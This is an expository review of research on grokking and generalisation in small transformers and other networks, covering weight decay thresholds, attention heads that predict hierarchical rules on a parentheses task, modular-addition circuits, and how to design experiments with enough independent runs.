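To locate where decay acts in the network, the same paper identifies the direction in which the latest updates mostly move the attention weights. Before grokking, the gradient accounts for about 98% of the movement in that direction, but at grokking decay accounts for about 95%. Moving the weights slightly along this direction hardly affects the answers, but removing the main update directions from the weights lowers accuracy by 58 percentage points. Removing random directions has no effect.

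This experiment can't tell us whether decay acts mainly on useful circuits or on leftovers. Decoupled decay moves the weights straight towards zero, so a direction that comes mostly from decay points along the weights themselves. Removing that direction removes a large part of the weights, whereas removing a random direction removes almost none of them. This could explain the result even if decay doesn't act on anything essential, so the result isn't evidence against the removal claim.

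### A threshold that may be a deadline

If weight decay determines whether a network generalises, there might be a minimum strength below which it never does. Verma looked for one in 210 runs of a four-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 97, using 13 strengths of decay (λ). Half of the networks grok at a fitted value of λ = 0.0158, and almost none did at values well below that. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, at least about 90% grokked. At λ = 10, all the attention heads became identical and the network failed.

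Stronger weight decay also made grokking faster. Grokking took 1,090 epochs, or passes through the training data, at λ = 0.1 and 83 at λ = 2. The total decay before grokking, λ times the number of epochs, rose by about half, from 109 to 166, while the number of epochs fell by a factor of 13.

The threshold may therefore depend partly on how long the network is trained. At λ = 0.0158, a similar total would take roughly 7,000 to 10,500 epochs, so a shorter run would end before the network had time to generalise. Verma calculates, from how fast the norm falls, that the threshold is inversely proportional to the length of the run, so training for twice as long would halve it.

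In a later experiment that fits this reading, all ten ordinary runs at λ = 0.015 grokked, although the fitted curve suggests about half would. This is only a hint, because the settings may have differed in other ways. Still, a network's failure to generalise by the end of training is weak evidence that it never would.

Verma found similar transitions in three other kinds of network, at λ = 0.051 for a feed-forward network, 0.037 for an LSTM and 0.014 for Mamba, a newer sequence model. None of these uses attention, so the effect of weight decay on modular addition doesn't come only through attention.

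### Can another control on weight size replace decay?

Verma also reduced the weight norm directly. When a network's attention heads differed most, Verma clipped the norm to its median for that seed in one group of runs, reset two of the eight heads to new random weights in a second group, and let a third continue unchanged. Each group had ten seeds at both λ = 0.015 and λ = 0.05.

Every run in the analysis grokked. Resetting heads reduced later differences between heads, while clipping had no statistically significant effect. Verma concludes that these differences depend on what the heads do, not on the size of their weights.

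This comparison can't show whether clipping could replace decay, because decay remained on in all three groups. It also measured differences between heads, not the rule a network follows. The finding is compatible both with decay choosing the rule and with decay only removing unused circuits.

The earlier experiment that held the norm fixed comes closer to a replacement, but the repeated rescaling that Truong, Doan and colleagues used still resembles decay. When a gradient step increases the total norm, rescaling shrinks all the weights, including those that receive no gradient. Leftover circuits can therefore fade even though the total norm stays the same.

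Grokking at a fixed norm therefore doesn't rule out the gradual removal of unused weights. Rescaling the weights only once doesn't gradually remove them, because it leaves the proportions between circuits unchanged. A single rescaling had little effect in the same experiment, which fits the removal claim slightly better than the idea that small weights alone favour the rule.

### Grokking without weight decay

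Some networks learn the general rule without weight decay, including a few in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* and others in *When Data Falls Short*. Verma also cites work by Alper Yıldırım (2026) in which transformers with uniform attention learned modular arithmetic without weight decay or the usual delay.

These cases show that a network doesn't need weight decay to learn the general rule on modular arithmetic. Something else can favour that rule, such as the network's design or a bias of gradient descent towards efficient circuits. Decay can still make a large difference. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, it raised the success rate from two in ten to nine in ten.

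The same evidence counts against the strongest version of the removal claim, which is that networks trained without weight decay always build the general circuit but fail to use it, so decay only has to clear away the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues concluded that decay drives the formation of the circular method as well as the later cleanup.

Ali's experiments show no comparable success at composing operations without weight decay. The case that weight decay determines which rule the model learns is therefore stronger for this task, at least within 20,000 steps.

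### How much decay did the networks receive?

Both claims need decay to have enough time to act. The table gives the cumulative decay (ηλT) in each experiment:

| Task | Optimiser and batch size | η | λ | Steps (T) | ηλT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing operations | AdamW, 128 | 0.003 | 0.001 throughout, or 0.004 for a quarter | 20,000 | 0.06 |
| Composing operations | SGD with momentum, 128 | 0.1 | 0.001 throughout, or 0.004 for a quarter | 20,000 | 2 |
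| Parity with a shortcut | AdamW, 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.1 or 0.4 | 60,000 | 6 or 24 |
| Addition modulo 97, until grokking | AdamW, 512 | 0.001 | 0.1 to 2 | about 10,900 to 830 | about 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Judging parentheses | Batch size B | 0.0001 | at most 0.01 | 1,000,000/B | at most 1/B |

The figures for addition modulo 97 assume about ten steps per epoch, based on the size of Verma's training set. Verma sometimes uses "epochs" and "steps" interchangeably, so the true figures could be ten times smaller. But the figures based on ten steps per epoch are close to the 1.0 to 1.3 implied by the delays that Truong, Truong and colleagues measured on the same task.

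More decay doesn't always help a network find a rule. In Chou and Hoang's parity task, two-layer, two-head networks trained with the most reliable shortcut found the rule about as often at a total decay of 6 as at 24, and most of those that found it at 24 later lost it. Chou and Hoang trained no networks without decay, so their results can't show whether decay was needed to find the rule.

The total of 0.06 is far too small for shrinkage alone to explain why weight decay raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 15% to over 90% on this task. That total would reduce an idle weight by 6%, which is not enough to remove a circuit. In the norm-based formula, it would be enough to move a network to a rule with a norm 6% smaller, but not to one with a third of the norm.

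One possible explanation is that the decay was much stronger than the paper's update rule implies. The rule multiplies λ by the learning rate (η), but the "budget" of 20 that Ali reports leaves the learning rate out. If the training code left it out too, the true total would be 20, and several puzzling results would make more sense:

- **The first steps:** decay would shrink an idle weight by a third in 100 steps and by four fifths in 400, instead of by 0.1% and 0.5%. That could explain why starting the window slightly later matters so much.
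- **Failure at λ = 0.003:** each step would shrink the weights by 0.3%. That could be too strong. On modular addition, Verma's networks mostly grokked at 0.2% per step and failed at 1%, while those of Truong, Truong and colleagues mostly failed at 0.2%.
- **Fast grokking:** the network that learned addition modulo 67 in 700 steps used λ = 0.01. Its total would be 7 instead of 0.02, which is much closer to what other networks needed.

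This is an inference from the published numbers, and checking the code would confirm or refute it. If the total really was 0.06, neither shrinking norms nor pruning would explain the result, and weight decay must have had a small but steady influence on the direction of training.

The SGD runs are easier to interpret because their total decay was 2 even by the written rule, enough to shrink a weight that receives no gradient by 86%. Decay in only the second quarter of training gave 99% accuracy on unseen pairs, compared with 32% for decay in only the first quarter and 52% for decay throughout. The advantage of the second quarter therefore doesn't depend on how AdamW rescales gradients.

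### What pruning explains about parentheses

The parentheses sweep provides the best evidence for the removal claim. In a later version of their paper, Li and colleagues report that 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without decay followed First-Symbol. All 60 one-layer networks trained with decay followed Equal-Count.

The First-Symbol networks could already distinguish equal from unequal counts, so weight decay could have produced Equal-Count just by removing the check on the first symbol.

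Even here, with 100 strings per batch, decoupled decay would be far too weak to prune anything. An L2 penalty inside Adam could prune weights, because Adam can turn a small but consistent gradient into a step nearly as large as the learning rate. Over 10,000 steps at η = 0.0001, an unused weight could move by up to 1, more than enough to bring most weights to zero.

If weight decay only prunes unused circuits, it should also remove the check for negative balances in deeper networks and favour Equal-Count, because a network that counts exactly doesn't need that check on in-distribution strings. Three-layer networks did move towards Equal-Count under decay, but two-layer networks moved towards Nested. Pruning can't explain the two-layer result unless the check was helping those networks correct errors in their counting.

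Li and colleagues also identified a type of attention head that was more common in networks trained with decay. Making all attention uniform lowered accuracy on in-distribution strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and it generally moved networks with these heads closer to Nested on the OOD strings. Decay therefore encouraged an attention pattern that the training task hardly needed and that interfered with the Nested rule. On parentheses, removing unused circuits explains decay's effect well in one-layer networks, but in deeper networks decay also affects which circuits form.

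## What attention patterns reveal about the learned rule

Depth and weight decay change a network's circuits as well as its answers, so researchers may be able to tell which rule a network has learned by examining its internal activity. Activity on in-distribution strings might show which rule the network will follow on unfamiliar ones. It might also show how the network computes that rule, though this has proved much harder to establish.

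### Heads that track the running balance

Li and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends from the end token to each parenthesis. They call the parenthesis at position j a violation token if the running balance there is negative, meaning that there have been fewer opening than closing parentheses so far, or o(j) < c(j).

A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates the violation tokens from the other parentheses, with either group getting more attention. If a head does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of token, it counts as a hierarchical head. Almost all such heads belong to one of two types:

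- **Violation-detecting heads** give more attention to violation tokens.
- **Sign-matching heads** give more attention to violation tokens if the string ends with a negative balance, and to the other tokens if it doesn't.

The string `)(())(` shows the difference. The attention weights in this table are invented for illustration, and the remaining 0.10 in each row goes to the beginning and end tokens.

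| Symbol | ) | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running balance | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation token? | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Violation-detecting head | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sign-matching head | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A threshold of 0.1 separates the two groups in each row, so both heads track violations here. If the last symbol were ")", the balance would end at −2 and that symbol would also be a violation token. The violation-detecting head would still attend more to the violation tokens, and the sign-matching head would switch to them.

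Among the networks with hierarchical heads on ID strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type and 8% both.

ID strings can't show what a sign-matching head does when the final balance is zero. An ID string with a violation token always has unequal counts, so its final balance is never zero, whereas an OOD string always has a final balance of zero. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on ID strings consistently favoured violation tokens on OOD strings. The training data therefore don't determine how these heads behave on OOD strings, just as they don't determine which rule the network learns.

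### Predicting the rule from ID strings

Li and colleagues used the attention heads to predict which rule each of the 180 networks with two or three layers had learned. They predicted Nested if a network had at least one hierarchical head on ID strings, and counted the prediction as correct if the network rejected more than half of the OOD strings. This threshold is much looser than the 90% used earlier for networks that had approximately learned Nested.

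The prediction had a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the networks with a hierarchical head were on the Nested side, so finding such a head is strong evidence that a network leans towards Nested. Its recall was 0.68, meaning that nearly a third of the networks on the Nested side had no such head.

They also tested predictions on networks held out from the analysis, this time counting a network as Nested if it fell in the Nested cluster of their t-SNE plot. They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows Nested above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

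| Predictor | Random split of all 270 networks | One depth-and-decay setting held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on ID strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics on ID strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, weight decay and number of heads | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random splits, the hyperparameters predict the rule better than the network's internals do. When a setting is held out, the hyperparameters' performance falls almost to chance. This drop was almost inevitable, because the 30 held-out networks all have the same depth and weight decay, so the hyperparameters can rank them only by number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The result shows that internals can help to distinguish networks with identical depth and weight decay, but hyperparameters may still be useful for predicting how a new setting will behave on average.

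The head rule also scores lower in the held-out test than on the random splits, probably because the random splits include easy comparisons. No one-layer network has hierarchical heads or follows the Nested rule, so the head rule never ranks one above a deeper network that follows Nested.

The five attention statistics include the average position a head attends to and the share of its attention on the last tenth of the string. None of them uses the running balance. A classifier trained on them did slightly better than the head rule, so researchers could make these predictions without understanding what the heads do. But to train the classifier, they would need a set of networks whose rules they already knew.

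### Flattening the attention

If hierarchical heads implement Nested, disabling them should make a network follow Nested less closely. Li and colleagues tested this by making all attention uniform, the ablation described earlier. OOD accuracy, scored by Nested, fell in networks with violation-detecting heads but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. They found the same pattern, with smaller effects, when they made attention uniform in one head at a time, and again when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the test strings.

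The two-layer solution described earlier, in which the end token averages flags that mark negative balances, suggests a reason. For `)(())(`, the flags at the two violation tokens are 1/2 and 1/6, and the others are zero. With the attention weights in the table above, the end token would receive:

- **Violation-detecting head:** 0.30 × 1/2 + 0.32 × 1/6 ≈ 0.20
- **Uniform attention over eight tokens:** (1/2 + 1/6) / 8 ≈ 0.08
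- **Sign-matching head:** 0.04 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1/6 ≈ 0.03

Flattening the attention would weaken the evidence of bad nesting in a network with the violation-detecting head but strengthen it in a network with the sign-matching head. The calculation shows how a head can track the balance accurately and still interfere with the rule, though the trained networks may not work this way.

A sign-matching head might instead help with counting. When a string ends with a negative balance, the head gathers information from other positions with a negative balance, which could strengthen the evidence that the counts are unequal. This requires the running balance at each position, as Nested does, so the head could be a sign that the network has computed these balances, even if the head doesn't help to apply Nested. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning Nested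 or a mechanism that malfunctions on OOD strings.

The contrast between the two types of head depends on how the researchers classify them. They used each head's behaviour on OOD strings for the ablation result, but its behaviour on ID strings for the predictions. Under the ID classification, flattening tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. The heads that suppress Nested are therefore not quite the same group as the heads that predict it. Some heads that match signs on ID strings favour violation tokens on OOD strings, where they may support the rule.

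Flattening hardly changed ID accuracy, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that compensate on familiar strings but are less reliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, an ablation that doesn't change ID accuracy reveals little about whether the network relies on the ablated mechanism for OOD data.

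### A head that predicts but isn't needed

A second test comes from 79 six-layer question-formation networks, in which Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network starts the question. They counted a head if it was in the first three layers and gave this auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80% of in-distribution sentences.

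Fifty-nine networks had such a head. Its presence predicted the hierarchical rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that 45 of the 59 networks with the head favoured the hierarchical rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without the head.

Li and colleagues call these "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" heads, but that name is more specific than the in-distribution sentences can support. The main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every one of them, so a head that attends to whichever auxiliary comes first would pass the same test. This could explain why 14 networks with the head didn't favour the hierarchical rule.

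Disabling these heads changed average out-of-distribution accuracy by less than one percentage point and left in-distribution accuracy perfect. Other heads may do the same job, or the networks may not use these heads to form the question.

### When the expected pattern is missing

A network can also follow a hierarchical rule without any attention pattern that researchers would recognise as hierarchical. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied two-layer networks that had to predict the next bracket in well-nested strings of two kinds of bracket, nested at most four deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network needs to know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket, so we might expect a head to attend to that bracket.

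Most of the networks had no such head, although all were at least 97% accurate on ID strings. Wen and colleagues compared attention patterns on one string across 40 random initialisations. The average sum of squared differences between patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

They also proved a constraint on attention in a simplified two-layer network, whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and the running balance. A matched pair such as `()` shouldn't affect which bracket has to close next, so the contributions of its two brackets to the second layer must cancel. Otherwise, their sum grows each time the same pair is inserted into a string, until it outweighs the rest of the string and the network can't predict which type of bracket to close.

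Perfect prediction at every length therefore requires these contributions to cancel, and many attention patterns, including uniform attention, meet this condition. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention to be uniform, trained networks still predicted brackets with over 99% accuracy.

The condition also helped to predict how well networks generalised to longer strings. Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings shorter than 28 symbols and tested them on strings of 400 to 500. Networks in which matched pairs came closer to cancelling were more accurate, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy further. But this measure describes how several parts of a network work together, so it would be hard to see in the attention pattern of a single head.

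Their task differs from judging whole strings, but the two-layer solution for Nested also uses uniform attention. This may be why so many networks on the Nested side have no hierarchical head, and it means the lack of such a head is only weak evidence against Nested.

### Several ways to add on a circle

Networks can even give the same answers to every possible input and differ inside. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give the name Clock to Nanda and colleagues' circular method of modular addition and describe an alternative, the Pizza. For one frequency w, the Pizza method works as follows:

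1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.
2. Find the midpoint between them. It lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the line depends only on the sum.
3. Use absolute values to identify the line, because the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles the angle to w(a + b).
4. Give each possible answer c the score |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

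The Clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), without the first factor in the Pizza's score. That factor makes the Pizza method unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. With 12 numbers, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one network trained on addition modulo 59, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

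Zhong and colleagues used two tests to distinguish the Pizza method from the Clock. They checked whether the score of the correct answer depended on a − b, as it should in the Pizza method, and whether small changes to the vectors for a and b had the same effect on the scores, which is true of the Pizza method but not generally of the Clock. One-layer networks with uniform attention tended to use the Pizza method, and those with ordinary attention the Clock. When the researchers blended the two kinds of attention, networks switched methods at a fairly sharp point, which came later in wider networks.

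Many networks used neither method. About 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Depth can therefore change how a network computes the same rule.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute how different the Clock and Pizza networks are. They analysed whole groups of neurons that share a frequency, including some from two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the disc that the Pizza method produces, and their activity depended on a − b. Across hundreds of networks, uniform and ordinary attention gave very similar results. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

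*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, argues that both methods are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one. A number can be found from its remainders in a similar way. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Whether two networks use the same mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

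Networks can also spread the same algorithm over different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained feed-forward networks on addition modulo 31. They counted the neurons in use with the formula

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²,

where a_j is the norm of neuron j's outgoing weights. If 256 neurons have equal weights, the count is 256, and if only one has any, it is 1. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the first hidden layer used about 154 of its 256 neurons. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that those for every neuron's incoming weights had the same size, it used about 254.

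Both kinds of network used the circular algorithm, and the checks showed no sign of the Pizza method. The networks reached 99.8% and 97.6% accuracy on unseen pairs. Sager and colleagues attribute the difference in size to the balance between each neuron's gradient and weight decay, since a neuron with a small gradient shrinks until it has almost no effect.

The larger circuits were also more robust to random deletion of neurons. An ablation's effect can therefore depend on how training has spread the computation, as well as on which algorithm the network uses.

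### The same path before and after grokking

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a late rise in accuracy means that the network has acquired a new mechanism. It uses questions that combine two facts, such as "When was Barack's wife born?" A network can answer by first finding the linking person, Michelle, and then looking up her date of birth.

The researchers trained transformers that use the same weights in every layer, which lets a network look up both facts in a two-step question with the same stored knowledge. The training data included 40,000 artificial facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-step question in training. The out-of-distribution (OOD) questions used these withheld facts. To follow the computation, the researchers decoded which person or thing the activity in each layer represented.

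The networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct link began to appear in the middle layers on out-of-distribution questions. The networks took much longer to use it reliably, and their answers settled only after a million steps.

In another run, He and colleagues added two-step questions that paired each withheld fact with an ordinary one, putting the withheld fact first in some questions and second in others. Within 300,000 training steps, every correct answer to the OOD questions came through the link, without the long delay. They conclude that networks develop this path early for ordinary facts, and that grokking gradually connects the withheld facts to it.

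When the added questions used the withheld facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the networks did not use the link to reach the correct answers. The researchers then taught the networks new facts. Networks that used the link could often answer a two-step question with a new fact in the first position, though not in the second. Networks that didn't use the link failed to combine new facts with old ones. Looking inside the networks therefore revealed a difference that did not show up in their accuracy on the original questions.

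He and colleagues say that grokked and non-grokked networks follow identical paths on in-distribution questions. However, their method detects only one point on the path, which two networks could reach in different ways. The results may also not apply to ordinary transformers, which have separate weights in each layer.

### Does an explanation have to be causal?

Many interpretability researchers accept an explanation only if changing the proposed mechanism changes the network's answers as expected. Li and colleagues argue for a different standard, under which an internal pattern is useful if it predicts what a network will do on unseen inputs, even if it doesn't cause the behaviour. They compare this to genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers.

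Causal evidence can improve predictions of whether a model will answer correctly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on five tasks, such as deciding whether an item's price falls within a given range. They located the activity that carries a key intermediate result, then copied it from a new question into one the model was known to answer correctly. If the answer changed as it should, they predicted that the model would get the new question right. On unfamiliar inputs, such as prices in lira instead of dollars, this method raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

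This is good evidence that causal features can predict more reliably than other internal features. But Huang and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, while Li and colleagues predicted which of two rules a whole network would follow. A pattern can still help predict which rule a network will follow even if it isn't part of the mechanism.

Causal tests provide stronger evidence than correlations, but they also don't always identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. Many circuits reproduced its answers perfectly, and two different algorithms both passed every causal test. They suggest that researchers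 could accept several explanations if each one lets them predict or control the network.

Li and colleagues varied depth and weight decay in a controlled sweep, so the differences in OOD behaviour are effects of those choices. How depth and weight decay produce these effects is still an open question.

Hierarchical heads, which predict Nested, appear only after the first layer. The ablations are evidence against these heads being the general reason a second layer helps, since many networks follow Nested more closely when their attention is made uniform. With uniform attention, the second layer still does a round of averaging, which may be all it has to contribute for the network to follow Nested.

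Weight decay makes sign-matching heads more common, and in two-layer networks it also makes Nested more common. Decay must favour Nested in some way other than by producing these heads, because flattening the attention strengthens Nested in networks where the heads match signs on OOD strings. Neither the predictions nor the ablations show what that other way is. A researcher could still use the heads to predict Nested, but relying only on prediction might lead them to infer wrongly that decay favours Nested by producing the heads.

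## How to design an experiment that separates the causes

Attention patterns and ablations help explain what a trained network does, but not why training produced that behaviour. To find out why, researchers have to change one possible cause, train many new networks and see how often each rule appears. This is difficult because changing depth or weight decay usually changes something else too.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed | What it is easily confused with |
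|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Number of layers | Number of weights, ηλT, data | Size of the network |
| Weight decay | λ, and when it applies | Learning rate, number of steps, form of decay | Learning rate, length of the run |
| Training data | Mix of strings on which the rules agree | Number of strings, their lengths, share of each label | Easier or harder training |
| Chance | Initial weights, data order, sample of strings | Everything else | Any of the other three |

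Researchers also need each network's answers to individual out-of-distribution strings at several points in training, because a final average can't show whether a run is still changing.

### Depth and the number of weights

In the parentheses sweep, the deeper networks also have more weights, from 53,000 with one layer to 153,000 with three. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, kept the size constant by narrowing the feed-forward blocks as they added layers, and left the attention heads unchanged.

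If each token's vector has d numbers and the feed-forward block has f units, a layer has about 4d² + 2df weights. The first term is for attention and the second for the feed-forward block. The parentheses networks have d = 64 and, judging by their size, f = 256, which gives 49,152 weights per layer. The same formula gives one-layer and three-layer networks of the same size as the two-layer one:

| Layers | Feed-forward units (f) | Weights in all layers |
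|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 98,304 |
| 2 | 256 | 98,304 |
| 3 | 128 | 98,304 |

Petty and colleagues used language models with 41, 134 and 374 million weights. At equal size, deeper models were generally better at interpreting new combinations of familiar words and structures, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Even the deepest models consistently failed when the sentence structure was new. Language modelling got worse once f fell below d, but f is at least d in all three networks above.

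Deeper models also had a lower loss on in-distribution data, which might have explained why they generalised better. Petty and colleagues therefore compared models at the points in training where their in-distribution loss was equal, and the deeper ones still generalised better. The same check would be useful for the parentheses task, where networks with the same in-distribution accuracy can still differ in loss.

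Equalising the number of weights gives the one-layer network 640 feed-forward units instead of 256. The one-layer solution for Nested uses a separate unit for each position, so the extra units could make that solution easier to learn. Researchers should therefore compare depths both at equal width and with equal numbers of weights. If two-layer networks favour Nested in both comparisons, size is unlikely to be the reason.

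Looped transformers apply the same layer several times, which adds depth without adding weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that, on reasoning problems, they can match ordinary networks that do the same amount of computation, with far fewer weights. A single layer with two heads, applied twice, could compute Nested the way the two-layer solution does, using a different head to average on each pass. If this network learned Nested with only 53,000 weights, the second step of computation would be a better explanation than size.

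Sharing a layer can also change what a network learns. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports that looped networks solved a task on which ordinary networks of the same effective depth failed, even though the ordinary networks had eight times as many weights. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that repeating shared layers improved results on much longer inputs more than adding ordinary layers did. A looped network that learns Nested would show that extra weights aren't necessary, but sharing might also make the rule easier for it to learn than for an ordinary two-layer network.

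A shared layer also trains differently, because its gradient is the sum of the gradients from each use (*DeepLoop*, 2026). If these gradients point the same way, three uses make the update up to three times as large, and that update changes all three uses. AdamW's rescaling should remove much of the difference in update size, but researchers would need to check this.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* shows how other differences between networks can confound a comparison of depths. Its two-layer feed-forward networks usually grokked, its four-layer networks never did, and three of its five eight-layer networks did. But the eight-layer networks were also twice as wide and used residual connections and layer normalisation. The paper concludes that deeper networks need such stabilisation.

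Another experiment in the same paper casts doubt on that conclusion. All five four-layer networks grokked without the extra connections when the width, learning rate and weight decay were different. The failure at four layers therefore depended on the settings as well as the depth.

### Weight decay, learning rate and run length

Changing λ alone also changes the cumulative decay ηλT. This makes results from different studies hard to compare, though it doesn't confound comparisons within one depth. It also confounds comparisons between depths if each depth has its own learning rate, because the same λ then shrinks the weights at different rates.

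Matching ηλT (learning rate × weight decay × training steps) across depths is a reasonable first step. Pracher and colleagues trained 1,890 networks with 42 learning rates and 45 strengths of weight decay. The learning rate at the boundary between memorising and grokking was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if the boundary depends on the product ηλ. Networks that grokked typically did so when ηλ times the number of steps reached about 0.92. Each combination had only one seed, but the boundary is estimated from many combinations.

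Matching ηλT, the product of learning rate, weight decay and training steps, isn't enough. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the four-layer networks that all failed had an ηλT of 8 over 400,000 steps, and those that all succeeded had an ηλT of 6. The successful networks had three times the learning rate, a quarter of the weight decay and twice the width. A study should therefore test at least one value of ηλT with two different settings, such as by doubling η and halving λ. If the results differ, ηλT alone doesn't determine the outcome.

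### Runs that have not generalised yet

A run that ends before the network has learned a rule is censored, which means that researchers know only that the change would take longer than the run lasted. Leaving censored runs out of an average can reverse a result, as it does in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*:

| Layers | Delay before grokking, in thousands of steps | Average without unfinished runs | Median of all five |
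|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, 26, 32, 210, not within 400 | 72 | 32 |
| 8 | 24, 28, 48, not within 400, not within 400 | 33 | 48 |

The eight-layer networks are more than twice as fast on average, partly because the average leaves out two of the slowest runs, which did not finish. The median can include those runs because it depends only on the third-fastest, and by that measure the two-layer networks are faster. Five seeds are too few to tell which depth is faster.

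When runs stop at different times, researchers can use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share of runs that have not yet generalised. The estimate starts at 100%. Each time a run generalises, researchers multiply the estimate by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of runs that were still in training and had not generalised just before that point. A run that stops without generalising counts in k until it stops.

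The same problem affects the choice between Equal-Count and Nested. Networks usually learn Nested late, so stopping training at a fixed point could make slower networks seem biased toward another rule. Networks can also stop following a rule they have learned, so a study should record when each network first follows the rule and whether it still does at the end of training.

### How many independent runs?

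Li and colleagues trained 30 networks for each combination of depth and decay, but these networks are not independent, because six shared each weight seed and ten shared each data order. All 270 networks also drew on the same 200,000 training strings, so the sweep can't show how much the results depend on that sample.

If n runs come in groups of m and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

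n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With groups of six and ρ = 0.3, for example, 30 runs are worth about 12. The actual correlation is unknown, and the shared data orders could reduce the number further. Giving every run its own weight seed, data order and sample of strings avoids the problem at no extra cost.

A fixed seed doesn't fully determine the outcome. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* trained networks from the same 300 seeds with one processor thread and then with four, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. The number of networks that generalised rose only from 74 to 81, but 49 seeds changed outcome. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds and also had almost no effect on the overall rate. Researchers should therefore compare rates across many seeds on the same hardware and software.

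A few runs with the same outcome are weak evidence about the success rate. If three runs out of three succeed, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 29%, because 0.29³ ≈ 0.025. For twelve out of twelve, it extends down to 74%. Ali's main experiments used three seeds, which could therefore all succeed at a setting that usually fails.

Comparing two settings takes more runs. To tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

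n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs, where p is the average of the two rates. For 20% and 50%, this gives 39. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, needs about 45. With 12 runs per group, the chance of detecting this difference is only about one in three. Telling 20% from 35% takes about 138 runs per group.

### Tasks small enough to check completely

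Very small tasks make so many runs practical. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) used arithmetic tasks with about 100 possible inputs, so each test could cover all of them. Ootani trained models of three sizes, with about 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights, using 12 seeds per setting. A model counted as generalising if it got at least 70% of the unseen inputs right in two successive tests. Ootani treated models that never did so as censored.

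When a task has so few inputs, an experimenter can calculate the best accuracy that the training examples allow. Ootani removed every training example in which certain numbers appeared in a given position, so a model could only guess how those numbers behave there. Removing none, one, two or three numbers limited the expected accuracy on the 30 unseen inputs to 100%, 71%, 43% and 14% respectively. In 144 runs, no model's final accuracy was significantly above its limit.

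Fewer models generalised as the limit fell. This is partly true by definition, because limits of 43% and 14% almost rule out an accuracy of 70%. Calculating the limit still helps distinguish a model that failed to learn from one that lacked the necessary information.

The best expected score on the OOD parentheses strings depends on which rules the researcher considers. If Equal-Count and Nested are the only candidates and are equally likely, no learner's expected score can exceed 50%. A score of 90% by the Nested standard therefore shows a bias towards Nested rather than better use of the evidence.

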